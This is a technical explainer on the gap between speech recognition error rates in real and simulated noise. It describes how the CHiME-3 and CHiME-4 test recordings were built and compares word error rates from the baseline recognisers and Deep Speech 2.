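# Speech recognition in real and simulated noise: measuring, explaining and closing the gap

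## Speech recognition, noise and the three test conditions

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written words. Dictation programs, captioning services and voice assistants depend on it, and it works very well for a person reading aloud in a quiet room. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, put the errors of good systems at roughly 1 to 3% of words on English audiobooks and about 25% at a dinner party recorded with distant microphones. People in conversation speak faster and less clearly than people reading, and at the dinner party the microphones are also further away and the room is noisier.

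Engineers can easily simulate noisy speech by adding recorded noise to speech from a quiet room, and for about 25 years much of the evidence on noisy speech recognition has come from such simulations. Researchers have measured how well those results carry over to people speaking in real noise, such as on a bus or in a café, but so far their measurements disagree.

### What a recogniser does

A traditional recogniser works in stages. Software cuts the signal into short overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and reduces each window to a few dozen numbers that describe how its energy is spread over low and high frequencies. The acoustic model compares these numbers with the sounds of the language and estimates how well each sound fits. A pronunciation dictionary connects sounds to words. The language model contributes the probability of a word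 sequence regardless of what the microphone picked up: in financial news "ten thousand shares" is a better bet than "ten thousand chairs". The recogniser then searches for the word sequence W with the highest value of

P(sound | W) × P(W),

where the first factor comes from the acoustic model and the second from the language model.

In noisy places, a front end often cleans the sound before the recogniser receives it. If the device has several microphones, the front end is usually a beamformer, which favours sound from the talker's direction by using small differences in when and how strongly sound reaches each microphone.

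*The third 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2015) describes the reference system for CHiME-3, a 2015 research contest on recognising speech in noise. The system had all three parts. A beamformer merged the signals from six microphones around a tablet computer into one. The acoustic model was a seven-layer neural network that took in eleven successive windows at a time. The language model predicted each word from the two before it.

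Newer systems combine most of these stages in a single "end-to-end" network. In the common encoder-decoder design, the encoder turns the sound into a series of internal vectors, and the decoder writes the text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the sound and the text so far. Such a network learns a language model implicitly from its training transcripts, but engineers can still add a separate one to rescore a shortlist of candidate sentences. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reports that industry had largely moved to end-to-end recognisers by the end of the 2010s, and that most teams in the latest CHiME contests used them too. All of those teams still kept a separate front end.

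The traditional division into front end, acoustic model and language model therefore remains useful for tracing errors. A front end may leave noise in, or it may damage the speech while removing the noise. Droppo and Acero, in *Environmental Robustness*, warn that enhancement designed for human ears does not always help a recogniser, because people and machines tolerate different distortions. A language model can hide a weakness of the acoustic model by predicting the right word from its neighbours, which is easier in newspaper sentences than in dinner-table conversation.

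### Counting the errors

The usual score is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript, finds the alignment that needs the fewest corrections, and counts words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words actually spoken,

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a talker says 20 words and the recogniser gets two wrong, misses one and adds one. That makes four errors in 20 words, a word error rate (WER) of 20%. Because a recogniser can add any number of words, the WER can exceed 100%, as occasionally happens in loud noise.

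Older papers use other scores. Results on the Aurora tests, an earlier series, often appear as word accuracy, which is 100 minus the WER. CHiME-1 counted only two keywords in each six-word command, so its percentages are not directly comparable with WER or word accuracy. WER gives every word the same weight, however much it matters to the reader. Cornell and colleagues had language models summarise office meetings from automatic transcripts, and some transcripts with error rates above 50% gave summaries about as good as those from transcripts with error rates around 11%.

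### Noise level, echoes and the mixing model

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) expresses the power of the speech relative to the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log10(speech energy / noise energy).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the speech and noise are equally strong. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the energy of the noise, and at −5 dB about a third of it. Droppo and Acero describe anything above 30 dB as sounding quite free of noise. They illustrate the effect of noise on an unprepared recogniser with a spoken-digit system trained only on clean speech. Its word accuracy was 99.6% on clean recordings, 94.6% at 20 dB, a level most listeners would call mild, and 15.4% at 0 dB. They attribute the drop to mismatch, because recognition is pattern matching and the noisy patterns were unlike anything in the training data.

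Noise is only part of what separates a talker's voice from the recording of it. Sound also reaches the microphone by way of walls, tables and the device itself. A handclap in a stairwell makes this audible, as one sharp sound followed by a tail of reflections. The impulse response is the filter that describes this change between a source and a microphone. It lists how strongly the sound arrives at once, one sample later, two samples later, and so on. If s is the speech at the mouth, h the impulse response and n the noise at the microphone, the recorded signal x at time t is

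x(t) = h(0)s(t) + h(1)s(t − 1) + h(2)s(t − 2) + … + n(t).

The recorded sound is the speech filtered by the impulse response h, plus the noise n. With several microphones, each has its own h and n. When the talker or the device moves, h changes over time.

At everyday loudness, sound waves add up in this way, so the model is physically sound. With exactly the right s, h and n, a recogniser would perform equally well on the simulated recording and the original. Any systematic difference between real and simulated recordings must therefore come from an error in the voice, the filter or the noise, or from something the equation omits, such as a microphone that cuts out.

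The recipe for simulation follows from the equation. Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, sets it out for the Aurora 4 test. Software cuts a random stretch of noise as long as the sentence, measures the energy of both, multiplies the noise by a factor that produces the desired SNR, and adds the two. The factor is the square root of

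speech energy / (noise energy × 10^(SNR/10)).

If speech and noise start out equally strong and the target is 10 dB, the noise shrinks to about 0.32 of its amplitude.

An SNR of "5 dB" may mean different things in different papers. Hirsch measured the energy of speech and noise after passing both through a telephone-band filter, whereas one part of CHiME-2 took the median over 200-millisecond windows. Researchers have to estimate the SNR of speech recorded live in noise, because nobody set it. The CHiME-3 organisers gave an average of about 5 dB in their 2015 paper, but *The CHiME challenges* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2017) listed the same contest at −5 to 0 dB.

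### Clean, simulated noisy and real noisy speech

Clean speech is speech recorded in quiet. Real noisy speech is spoken and recorded in a noisy place. Simulated noisy speech is clean speech with noise added by computer.

These definitions depend on where the person was speaking. Noise recorded in a real café and added to a sentence recorded in a studio still makes simulated noisy speech. Many papers call such material "real noise", which is a fair description of the noise itself. Hirsch used recordings from cars, restaurants, streets, airports and railway stations, and *NOIZEUS*, a collection for testing speech enhancement, was made in much the same way by adding noise from the Aurora database to clean sentences. The talkers did not hear the noise in either case, and people who do hear it change how they speak. Many raise their voice and articulate differently, which is known as the Lombard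 effect, while others drop almost to a whisper on a bus so that fellow passengers will not overhear.

In their survey of test collections, Cornell and colleagues call a dataset "real-world" only if all its recordings are live. CHiME-3 and CHiME-4 do not qualify because they also contain simulated recordings, although their official rankings used only the live ones.

### From added noise to live recordings

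| Test | Speech | Noise | How they came together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora 2 (2000) | Strings of digits | Streets, cars, stations and others | Added by computer |
| Aurora 4 (2001) | Newspaper sentences read aloud | Streets, cars, stations and others | Added by computer |
| CHiME-1 (2011) | Six-word commands | A family living room | Added by computer, after filtering with a measured impulse response |
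| CHiME-2 (2013) | Commands; newspaper sentences | The same living room | As in CHiME-1, with small simulated movements in one track |
| CHiME-3 (2015), CHiME-4 (2016) | Newspaper sentences read aloud | Bus, café, pedestrian area, street junction | Spoken live in the noise, with simulated counterparts |
| CHiME-5 (2018), CHiME-6 (2020) | Conversation | Dinner parties in homes | Recorded live |
| CHiME-7 (2023), CHiME-8 (2024) | Conversation | Dinner parties, interviews and, in CHiME-8, office meetings | Recorded live |

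Early work favored simulation for good reasons, the most obvious being cost. Ko, Peddinti and colleagues write in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition* that developers often simulate the conditions they want because collecting data is expensive. The CHiME-3 training material, for example, contains 1,600 sentences spoken live and 7,138 simulated ones.

Simulation also lets the experimenter test the same recording of a voice at 9 dB and at −6 dB, so a rise in errors must come from the noise. The experimenter keeps the clean original too, which is valuable for training a front end and checking what it has removed. A live recording has no such original. In *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) show that even a headset microphone close to the talker's mouth is a poor substitute.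 In CHiME-3 it also picked up background noise, breathing and the pops of consonants such as "p", so they had to estimate the clean speech instead.

Droppo and Acero judged simulated noise adequate for testing because methods that did well on Aurora 2, where the noise was simulated, tended to do well on Aurora 3, which consisted of speech recorded in real cars. This agreement suggests that simulated noise can sort better methods from worse ones. But the two tests also differed in language and type of noise, so comparing their results cannot show how many extra errors a real car causes.

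Later designers made the simulations more realistic. For CHiME-1, they measured impulse responses in a living room, from a position two metres in front of a dummy head with microphones in its ears. They reached each target SNR by moving the sentence to a quieter or louder moment of the household recording, leaving the noise at its natural level. Critics objected that a talker who never moves is artificial. One track of CHiME-2 therefore used measurements at 121 points in a 20-centimetre square to simulate a talker who moved by up to five centimetres during a sentence. Teams that tried both versions scored equally well on both, so such small movements had little effect on their results.

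Larger doubts remained, because sentences read in a studio differ from sentences spoken in noise, the chosen SNRs might not be those that users meet, and a handful of measured filters cannot cover the variety of real rooms and devices. *The Third 'CHIME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2016) adds that SNR alone is a weak guide to the difficulty of live recordings, where the character of the noise and the talker's behaviour may matter more. The CHiME-3 organisers sent talkers out with a tablet to read newspaper sentences in four kinds of noisy place, recorded the same people in a sound-insulated booth, and built simulated counterparts of the noisy recordings. CHiME-4 reused this material and added tracks that limited systems to one or two microphones.

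The field then turned to conversation. *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) describes CHiME-5, a set of recordings from 20 dinner parties in real homes. At each party, four friends cooked, ate and talked for at least two hours. The recordings are much closer to how people use speech, but the older read sentences remain better for a controlled comparison of real and simulated noise, because nobody can repeat a spontaneous conversation word for word in a booth.

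### Is real noise harder?

*Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper on an end-to-end recogniser for English and Mandarin, tested its system in the three CHiME-3 conditions with a single microphone. The system fell further behind human listeners, in relative terms, in real noise than in added noise. This is one of the results that point towards the common claim that real noise is much harder for recognisers than simulated noise. But it measures the gap between machine and human rather than the gap between real and simulated speech, and it covers only one recogniser. We still need to ask whether real noise is harder than simulated noise, for which systems, and why.

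Whether real or simulated speech is harder to recognise varies. After training on noisy speech, the simpler of CHiME-3's two reference recognisers made far more errors on real than on simulated speech in the test set, which the organisers kept back for final scoring. In the development set, which teams used for tuning, it made as many errors on real speech as on simulated speech. Simulated speech was slightly harder for the single-microphone CHiME-4 systems in *Scenario Aware Speech Recognition* (2021). It was also slightly harder in *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017), where the same talkers read the same sentences in an apartment and in a studio.

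## How matched real and simulated recordings are made

A comparison of real and simulated noise is fair only if the two sets of recordings are otherwise alike. Earlier collections did not meet this condition. The organisers of the REVERB challenge, a contest on speech in echoing rooms, supplied both live and simulated recordings. They made the simulated ones by filtering studio speech with impulse responses from real rooms and adding recorded noise. But Vincent and colleagues point out that the talkers' distance from the microphones differed between the two sets, so a difference in error rates could be due to distance.

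The CHiME-3 organisers built each simulated development and test recording from one real recording, reusing its words, noise and SNR, along with an estimate of the talker's movements. Any shortcut in this procedure may contribute to a real–simulated gap.

### Recording the talkers

The organisers chose a person talking to a tablet computer because they wanted a situation that was commercially relevant but still difficult. The talker's mouth is usually 20 to 50 centimetres from a tablet, much further than from a phone, so noise is more likely to drown out the voice.

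The organisers built a frame around a Samsung Galaxy tablet and fitted six small clip-on microphones into it, three along the top edge and three along the bottom, about 10 centimetres apart. Five faced the talker, and the top middle one faced away because the organisers thought teams might use it to estimate the background noise. A portable recorder captured all six signals exactly in sync, while a second recorder captured a headset microphone worn by the talker. One button started both recorders, but their recordings could be up to 20 milliseconds out of sync.

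Six women and six men, all US English speakers aged about 20 to 50, read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. One track of CHiME-2 used the same material, which kept the two contests comparable. Each talker read about 100 sentences in the sound-insulated booth, where they could practise without distraction, and then about 100 in each of the four noisy places. They held the tablet however they liked, but after every ten sentences the screen prompted them to shift position, for example by laying the tablet on a table, to vary their posture across the recordings. The organisers kept the recording level fixed so that loudness is comparable between sessions.

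Talkers repeated each sentence until they had read it properly, and annotators then picked the best attempt. In 59 of the 4,560 live sentences, that attempt still differed from the text, so the annotators corrected the transcript.

The organisers looked for noisy places where someone might use a tablet and where loud noise from several sources would persist. On buses, the talker sat with the tablet over their lap while windows rattled and the road shook the device. In cafés, the organisers picked noisy tables but avoided ones where the microphones would record a neighbour's conversation clearly enough to understand. The pedestrian areas included shopping streets and large indoor spaces such as station ticket halls. The organisers made the street recordings on the pavement beside busy junctions, where traffic stopped and started at the lights.

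The organisers also recorded eight hours of background noise on its own. They visited four more locations of each kind and recorded for half an hour at each, holding the tablet as if using it but not speaking.

### Dividing up the sentences

| Set | Real utterances | Simulated utterances | Speech in the simulated part | Noise in the simulated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,600 | 7,138 | Studio readings by 83 other speakers | Separate background recordings |
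| Development | 1,640 | 1,640 | Booth readings by the development talkers | Live recordings with the speech subtracted |
| Test | 1,320 | 1,320 | Booth readings by the test talkers | Live recordings with the speech subtracted |

Two women and two men recorded the live speech for each set. The sets share no talkers, buses, cafés, pedestrian areas or streets, so a recogniser cannot score well by learning particular voices or places.

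The development set has 410 different sentences and the test set 330. In each of the four noisy places, the four talkers split the whole list at random, each reading a quarter. This gives 4 × 410 = 1,640 live utterances for development and 4 × 330 = 1,320 for testing. The organisers' 2017 overview gives 409 development sentences and 1,636 utterances, but the difference is too small to affect any result.

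### Recovering the noise from a live recording

Suppose a talker on a bus reads a sentence into the tablet. Making the simulated counterpart requires the bus noise at each tablet microphone during those seconds, without the talker's voice. No microphone recorded that noise alone, so the organisers estimated it with the help of the headset microphone, which sits close to the mouth and picks up mostly speech.

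Their method is least squares. Software splits every signal into half-overlapping frames of 16 milliseconds, and each frame into frequencies. It then finds, for each frequency, the filter that comes closest to turning the headset signal into the tablet signal. If C(n) is the headset signal in frame n at some frequency, and X(n) the tablet signal, the estimated speech at the tablet is

S(n) = A(−3)C(n + 3) + A(−2)C(n + 2) + … + A(8)C(n − 8),

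and the estimated noise is whatever remains:

B(n) = X(n) − S(n).

The software chooses the twelve coefficients A that make the sum of |B(n)|² as small as possible.

A single coefficient is enough to show the principle. Say the headset values are 1, 2 and −1, and the tablet values 0.6, 0.9 and −0.4. The best coefficient is

(1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.4) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 2.8 / 6 ≈ 0.47.

The speech estimate is then 0.47, 0.93 and −0.47, which leaves 0.13, −0.03 and 0.07 as noise.

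The real calculation uses twelve coefficients to allow for early reflections and imperfect timing between the two recorders. Successive frames start 8 milliseconds apart, so the terms from C(n + 1) to C(n + 3) reach 24 milliseconds ahead, enough to cover a headset recording that runs 20 milliseconds late. Because the talker and tablet move, the software fits a new filter for each block of about 250 milliseconds. It varies the block length so that each block contains a similar amount of speech.

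### What an unclean headset signal does to the noise

The calculation treats the headset signal as clean speech, but the headset also picks up some noise. Least squares treats any part of the tablet signal that rises and falls with the headset signal as speech. If the roar of a lorry reaches both microphones, some of it ends up in the speech estimate instead of the noise estimate.

This makes the noise seem weaker than it was and the speech stronger. For example, if the speech in a recording has twice the energy of the noise, the SNR is 3 dB. If a fifth of the noise energy ends up in the speech estimate, the ratio becomes 2.2 to 0.8, or 4.4 dB. The simulated copy is made with the weaker noise and the inflated SNR, so it is easier to recognise than the real recording.

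Nobody knows how large this error is in CHiME-3. Barker and colleagues (2016) noticed that the estimated SNRs varied less between places than the noise levels did. They suspected that noise in the headset signal had inflated the estimates in the loudest places. But talkers also spoke louder beside traffic and more softly on quiet buses, which would narrow the range too, and they could not separate the two explanations with the data they had.

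The fit can also err in the other direction and miss some of the speech. That speech stays in the noise, so the simulated recording contains a faint remnant of the live reading underneath the booth reading. Vincent and colleagues compared the estimated speech with the booth speech for one development sentence. The filter had removed the headset's popping consonants, but the result was still visibly noisier than the booth recording. Other sentences looked similar.

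### Placing the booth sentence in the noise

Ideally, the organisers would have made the simulation by passing the booth sentence through the filters they had just estimated from the live recordings. They decided against this because the filters were too unreliable. A filter estimated from a fraction of a second of noisy sound may separate speech from noise reasonably well but still describe the path from mouth to microphone poorly.

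They used the talker's position instead. A voice reaches the six microphones at slightly different times. If one microphone is 10 centimetres further from the mouth than another, the sound arrives there about 0.3 milliseconds later, or nearly five samples at the corpus's rate of 16,000 samples per second. For each candidate position in front of the tablet, the software calculates the delays a talker there would cause and checks how well the six signals line up after correcting for them. It then tracks the best-matching position through the sentence.

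The software uses this track to calculate a time delay for each microphone and applies it to the booth recording. The impulse response h in the previous section's mixing model then has only one non-zero value, whose position shifts as the talker moves. Each microphone receives the same speech at the same strength, only at a slightly different time.

The program that does all this is public, and some of its details affect how closely a pair of recordings matches. The CHiME-4 version, *CHiME4_simulate_data* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2016), takes the booth speech from the headset channel, not the tablet. Because booth and live readings of a sentence differ in length, the program takes a section of the live recording as long as the booth reading, centred on the live sentence, and stretches or compresses the talker's movements to fit.

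When the program makes a new list of pairs, it looks for a booth recording of the right sentence, regardless of who read it. A pair can therefore match one person's live recording with another person's booth recording, as noted in a comment in the code. This happens because the organisers divided the sentences among the talkers, so each read only about a quarter of them in the booth. The mismatches even out over a whole set, because all four talkers contribute about equally to the real and simulated halves. Differences between the two halves are therefore meaningful, but a difference within one pair may partly reflect a change of speaker.

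### Setting the signal-to-noise ratio

The last step is to add speech and noise at the right levels, using the gain formula from the previous section. Take a speech power of 0.04, a noise power of 0.01 and a target of 5 dB. Since 10^0.5 is about 3.16, the noise needs the gain

g = √(0.04 / (0.01 × 3.16)) = √1.265 ≈ 1.12.

Before scaling, the speech had four times the power of the noise, a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB. Multiplying the noise by 1.12 raises its power to about 0.0126. The power ratio is then 0.04 / 0.0126, or about 3.16, which is the intended 5 dB.

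A common mistake is to use the amplitude ratio, 10^(SNR/20), where the formula needs the power ratio, 10^(SNR/10). In this example, the mistake would give a gain of 1.5 and an actual SNR of only 2.5 dB. Measuring the SNR of the finished mixture from its speech and noise parts reveals the mistake.

The CHiME program scales the speech and leaves the noise at its recorded level. In the example, it would multiply the speech by 1/1.12, or about 0.89, which gives the same 5 dB. It adds up the energy over all six microphones and applies one gain to all of them.

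Because the target comes from the live recording, the simulation preserves some of the talker's reaction to the noise. If someone raised their voice at a street junction, the simulation makes the booth sentence louder to match, but its pitch, timing and articulation remain those of a person reading in quiet.

### How the training simulation differs

The organisers wanted a lot of training data but had few live recordings. The original *Wall Street Journal* collection already contained studio readings of every training sentence, so they added noise to all of those readings.

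This noise comes from the eight hours of separate background, so no speech has to be subtracted from it and it contains no trace of a talker speaking into the tablet. For each studio sentence, the program takes a stretch of background from one kind of place and finds a live training recording of similar length from the same kind of place. From that recording it copies only the SNR and the time delays, which reflect the talker's movements. Each live recording is used this way for four or five simulated ones on average.

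The studio speech also needed an equalising filter, because different microphones had recorded it. The program calculates the average power spectrum of the booth recordings and that of the studio recordings, and multiplies each frequency in the studio speech by the square root of

booth power / studio power.

If the booth recordings have, on average, four times as much power as the studio speech at some frequency, the filter doubles the amplitude of the studio speech there. This corrects its overall tone but not differences between individual speakers.

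A real training utterance therefore has no simulated counterpart with the same voice and the same stretch of noise. The real and simulated training sets also differ in number of speakers (4 against 83) and utterances (1,600 against 7,138), which affects any comparison between recognisers trained on each. The contest rules allowed teams to improve the simulation if they kept each sentence with its original stretch of noise. This restriction was meant to make systems easier to compare and to keep teams from simply adding more data.

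### What the simulation leaves out

The organisers listed the main omissions themselves, partly in the code and partly in their papers.

| Effect | In the live recordings | In the simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Early reflections and reverberation | The voice also arrives by way of nearby surfaces, though weakly at this distance | The voice arrives by the direct path only |
| Microphone responses | Up to 5 dB apart at some frequencies | The same speech reaches all six microphones; only the noise carries their differences |
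| Microphone failures | Signals sometimes drop out | The added speech never drops out |
| SNR differences between microphones | The voice is stronger at some microphones than at others | The voice is equally strong at all six |
| Speech produced in noise | Loudness, pitch and articulation change | Only the overall loudness follows the live recording |

The first of these omissions matters most for certain beamformers, and the code includes a warning that their results on the simulated recordings will be too good.

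The microphones along the bottom edge recorded more energy at low frequencies and less at high frequencies than those along the top. The rear-facing microphone had the lowest SNR. In the simulated recordings, such differences can only come from the noise.

Channels failed for reasons such as loose battery connections, switches that reacted to vibration, and hands covering the microphones. To find failed channels, Barker and colleagues compared how the loudness of each channel rose and fell over a sentence. These patterns are normally very similar across forward-facing microphones, so a channel that matched none of the others had probably failed. Most failures affected three of the microphones. The test set had more failures because the organisers recorded it last, when the equipment had worn.

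When simulating new training data, the program skips any live or background recording in which one microphone is 20 dB or more below the strongest. It doesn't check for such failures in the development and test sets. If a microphone went dead during a live sentence, subtracting the speech leaves almost no noise in that channel, and the program then adds booth speech at full strength. The code therefore implies that a broken channel in the real recording can become a nearly clean one in the simulated copy.

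### CHiME-4 and access to the recordings

CHiME-4 kept the recordings and the simulation code, and added tracks with one and two microphones. It added them because Vincent and colleagues had found that reducing the number of microphones made a large difference to results, while changing the type of noise or the microphone between training and testing made little difference to most of them. The WER on the real test set was 11.3% with five microphones and a simple beamformer, and 22.8% with a single microphone. For the new tracks, the organisers selected microphones separately for each sentence to avoid those that had failed. These tracks therefore differ from the six-microphone track in the risk of microphone failure as well as in the number of microphones.

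The Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive of language recordings, distributes the corpus. Its catalogue entry, *CHiME3* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2017), lists about 342 hours of speech and 50 hours of background noise. These totals appear to count each microphone separately, since eight hours of noise recorded on six microphones would make 48 hours, close to the 50 listed. The package includes the simulation software.

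### A checklist for building such a set today

- Run every microphone, including the headset, from one clock. The noise estimate will then not depend on a filter that must also correct the timing.
- Have each talker read the same sentences in the booth and in the noise, so that both halves of a pair have the same voice. With the CHiME-3 design this would take about four times as much booth time.
- Recruit many more than four talkers per set. The typical loudness of the CHiME-3 talkers in the booth varied by almost 10 dB, and one test talker read much faster than everyone else. In a group of four, a single unusual person shifts the average.
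- Add a second booth session in which talkers hear the noise through closed headphones. This captures how they speak in noise without putting the noise on the recording.
- Measure impulse responses with the actual device, using a small loudspeaker where the mouth would be, in several real places at a quiet hour. Where this is impractical, ready-made collections can supply reflections. Treble, an acoustics software company, offers 3,085 impulse responses with a six-channel version of each, but another device will have its microphones in different positions.
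- Record background noise immediately before and after the live sentences, with someone holding the device. It will not be the same noise as during the sentence, but it provides a check on the level and tone of the estimate.
- Test the subtraction method on artificial mixtures first, where the true noise is available for comparison. Include some noise in the headset signal, and report how far the estimated SNR is off.
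- Check every channel for failures before mixing, and remove a faulty recording from both the real and the simulated set or from neither.
- Save the speech and noise parts of each mixture as separate files, as the program does in *CHiME3_simulate_data_patched_parallel* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2015). Store the gain with them, and note whether the SNR is an average over microphones, whether it includes pauses and whether it weights some frequencies more than others.
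- Keep the test talkers and locations out of the training set, and if possible record some of the test sentences on a second device and in a kind of place that the training set lacks. CHiME-3 used one tablet and the same four kinds of place throughout. In their 2017 overview, Barker and colleagues concede that real products face much greater differences between training and use.

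## How to read the clean, real and simulated error rates

Testing a recogniser on a collection like CHiME-3 produces three error rates: clean, real and simulated. The clean rate measures how well the recogniser handles these sentences and talkers without noise. The real rate minus the clean rate is the total increase in errors from talking in a noisy place, including the effect of any change in how people speak there. The simulated rate minus the clean rate is the increase from the added noise. The real rate minus the simulated rate is the real–simulated gap.

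On the CHiME-3 test sentences, this gap was about +12 points for one recogniser and −23 points for another. Both results date from 2015 and the error rates are out of date, but the reasons for the disagreement can still affect any comparison of real and simulated noise with a current recogniser.

### The CHiME-3 reference recognisers

The organisers supplied two recognisers that differ mainly in their acoustic model. The simpler one uses a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older method that describes each unit of speech sound with a blend of bell curves. The other uses the seven-layer neural network. Barker and colleagues trained both on the noisy training set, which combines real and simulated recordings. In both training and testing, the recognisers received only the signal from microphone 5, in the middle of the bottom edge.

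| Acoustic model | Set | Real WER (%) | Simulated WER (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | Development | 18.7 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| GMM | Test | 33.2 | 21.6 | +11.6 |
| Neural network | Development | 16.1 | 14.3 | +1.8 |
| Neural network | Test | 33.4 | 21.5 | +11.9 |

On the development set, the GMM recogniser had no gap between its error rates on real and simulated speech. On the test set, it got about one word in three wrong in real speech and about one in five in simulated speech. The neural network had nearly the same test gap as the GMM, but with either model the gap was at least 10 percentage points wider on the test set than on the development set. Vincent and colleagues attribute the wider gap mostly to the test talkers, who were harder to understand in noise than in the booth.

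The averages also hide large differences between places. The neural network's scores were:

| Place | Development: real | Simulated | Gap | Test: real | Simulated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 23.5 | 14.6 | +8.9 | 51.8 | 20.6 | +31.2 |
| Café | 13.8 | 17.5 | −3.7 | 34.7 | 23.8 | +10.9 |
| Pedestrian area | 11.4 | 11.2 | +0.2 | 27.2 | 21.7 | +5.5 |
| Street junction | 15.8 | 13.9 | +1.9 | 20.1 | 19.9 | +0.2 |

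Talkers read the same sentences in every place, so the overall gap between real and simulated error rates is the average of the gaps in the four places. On the test set, the error rate is on average 11.9 points higher in real noise than in simulated noise, but only the café has a gap close to that figure. The bus accounts for about two thirds of the overall gap. Without it, the average falls to 5.5 points, and at street junctions there is almost no gap. On the development set, the overall gap of 1.8 points combines a large positive gap on the bus with a negative one in the café.

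The simulated test error rates are also close together, ranging from 19.9 to 23.8%, while the real ones range from 20.1 to 51.8%. An engineer with only the simulated recordings would have concluded that the four places were about equally difficult and missed the higher error rate on buses.

### The CHiME-4 one-microphone recognisers

A year later, in the one-microphone track of CHiME-4, the test microphone varied from sentence to sentence, but the organisers still trained the recognisers on microphone 5. Vincent and colleagues give scores for three versions, and the last adds a stronger language model to the neural network.

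| Recogniser | Development: real | Simulated | Gap | Test: real | Simulated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 22.16 | 24.48 | −2.3 | 37.54 | 33.30 | +4.2 |
| Neural network | 14.67 | 15.67 | −1.0 | 27.68 | 24.13 | +3.6 |
| Neural network, stronger language model | 11.57 | 12.98 | −1.4 | 23.70 | 20.84 | +2.9 |

In all three versions, simulated speech was slightly harder on the development set and real speech was slightly harder on the test set. The gap between real and simulated speech on the test set is less than half the gap in CHiME-3.

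The test gap also shrinks from 4.2 to 2.9 points as the recogniser improves, because errors on the test set fell by 37% in both conditions between the weakest and the strongest version. Real speech produced 1.13 times as many errors as simulated speech with the first version, 1.15 times with the second and 1.14 times with the third. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence that the better versions have learned to cope with something peculiar to real noise.

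Vincent and colleagues prefer such relative improvements for comparing methods. They argue that real and simulated error rates will rarely agree exactly, because a person never reads a sentence the same way twice. Relative improvements may be enough for choosing between two front ends, but estimating how many errors users will see still requires the absolute error rate on real speech.

### Deep Speech 2 and human transcribers

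In December 2015, researchers at Baidu published a preprint of *Deep Speech 2* with results for the CHiME-3 test set. They trained their English recogniser on 11,940 hours of speech, mostly from other sources, and added noise from their own collection of audio clips to 40% of the utterances. They did not adapt the recogniser to CHiME-3. The table also includes results for its predecessor, Deep Speech 1, and for human transcribers.

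| Listener | Clean | Real | Simulated | Real–simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 1 | 6.30 | 67.94 | 80.27 | −12.3 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 3.34 | 21.79 | 45.05 | −23.3 |
| Human transcribers | 3.46 | 11.84 | 31.33 | −19.5 |

Here simulated speech is much harder than real speech for both people and machines. This is the opposite of the CHiME-3 baseline result on the same test set.

The human scores come from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two workers transcribed each clip, which they could replay as often as they liked, and the researchers counted only the more accurate transcript. This makes the human scores better than they would be in ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which of two transcripts is more accurate. But crowd workers who spend about 27 seconds on a transcript may do worse than careful professionals. The human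 scores are useful as a common reference for the three conditions, but they don't show the best that human listeners can do.

All these numbers come from the 2015 preprint of *Deep Speech 2*. A ten-page version appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2016, so a citation should specify the version.

### Different measures, different verdicts

The preprint's relative comparison with humans is the only one of six simple comparisons in which real speech looks worse for the Baidu recogniser.

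| Measure | Real | Simulated | Looks worse on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine WER (%) | 21.79 | 45.05 | Simulated |
| Machine WER minus its clean WER (points) | 18.5 | 41.7 | Simulated |
| Machine WER divided by its clean WER | 6.5 | 13.5 | Simulated |
| Machine WER minus human WER (points) | 10.0 | 13.7 | Simulated |
| Machine WER divided by human WER | 1.84 | 1.44 | Real |
| Machine word accuracy divided by human word accuracy | 0.89 | 0.80 | Simulated |

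The last two rows use the same four numbers. Counting errors makes the machine look worse relative to humans on real speech than on simulated speech, while counting correct words (100 minus the WER) does the opposite. Both calculations are valid, but a ratio of errors has less room to grow when humans also make many errors. Humans got 31.33% of the simulated words wrong, so a machine with a WER of 100% would have a ratio of only 3.2. On real speech, the same WER would give a ratio of 8.4.

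The ratio to clean speech has a different weakness. It can rise, making a recogniser appear less robust, even when the recogniser makes fewer errors in noise. From Deep Speech 1 to Deep Speech 2, the error rate on simulated speech fell from 80.27% to 45.05%, but the ratio rose from 12.7 to 13.5 because the error rate on clean speech fell by a larger proportion.

Small clean scores also make the ratio unstable. The Baidu researchers estimated that errors in the reference transcripts of their test sets rarely exceed 1%. If such errors accounted for one percentage point of every score, subtracting that point would raise the ratio of real to clean error rates from 6.5 to 8.9 (20.79 / 2.34), but the difference would remain 18.5 points.

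The choice of measure depends on the question:

- The WER on real speech is the best guide to the number of corrections a user will have to make, provided the recordings resemble the intended use.
- The difference from clean speech, in points, shows how many of those errors come with the noisy setting.
- The real–simulated gap shows how far a simulated test over- or understates the errors on real speech. It is best reported with both scores, since a gap of 3 points means something different at 5% than at 40%.
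- The comparison with humans helps to separate recordings that are simply hard to understand from those on which the machine has a particular weakness. Here the difference and the ratio should appear together, because they can disagree.

### Why the sign changes

No published experiment isolates why the gap is positive for the CHiME-3 baseline and negative for the Baidu recogniser. The talkers cannot explain the difference, since both results come from the same test set. Differences in the microphone, the way the simulation sets the SNR at each microphone, and the training data could contribute. The evidence for each is indirect, and much of what follows is inference.

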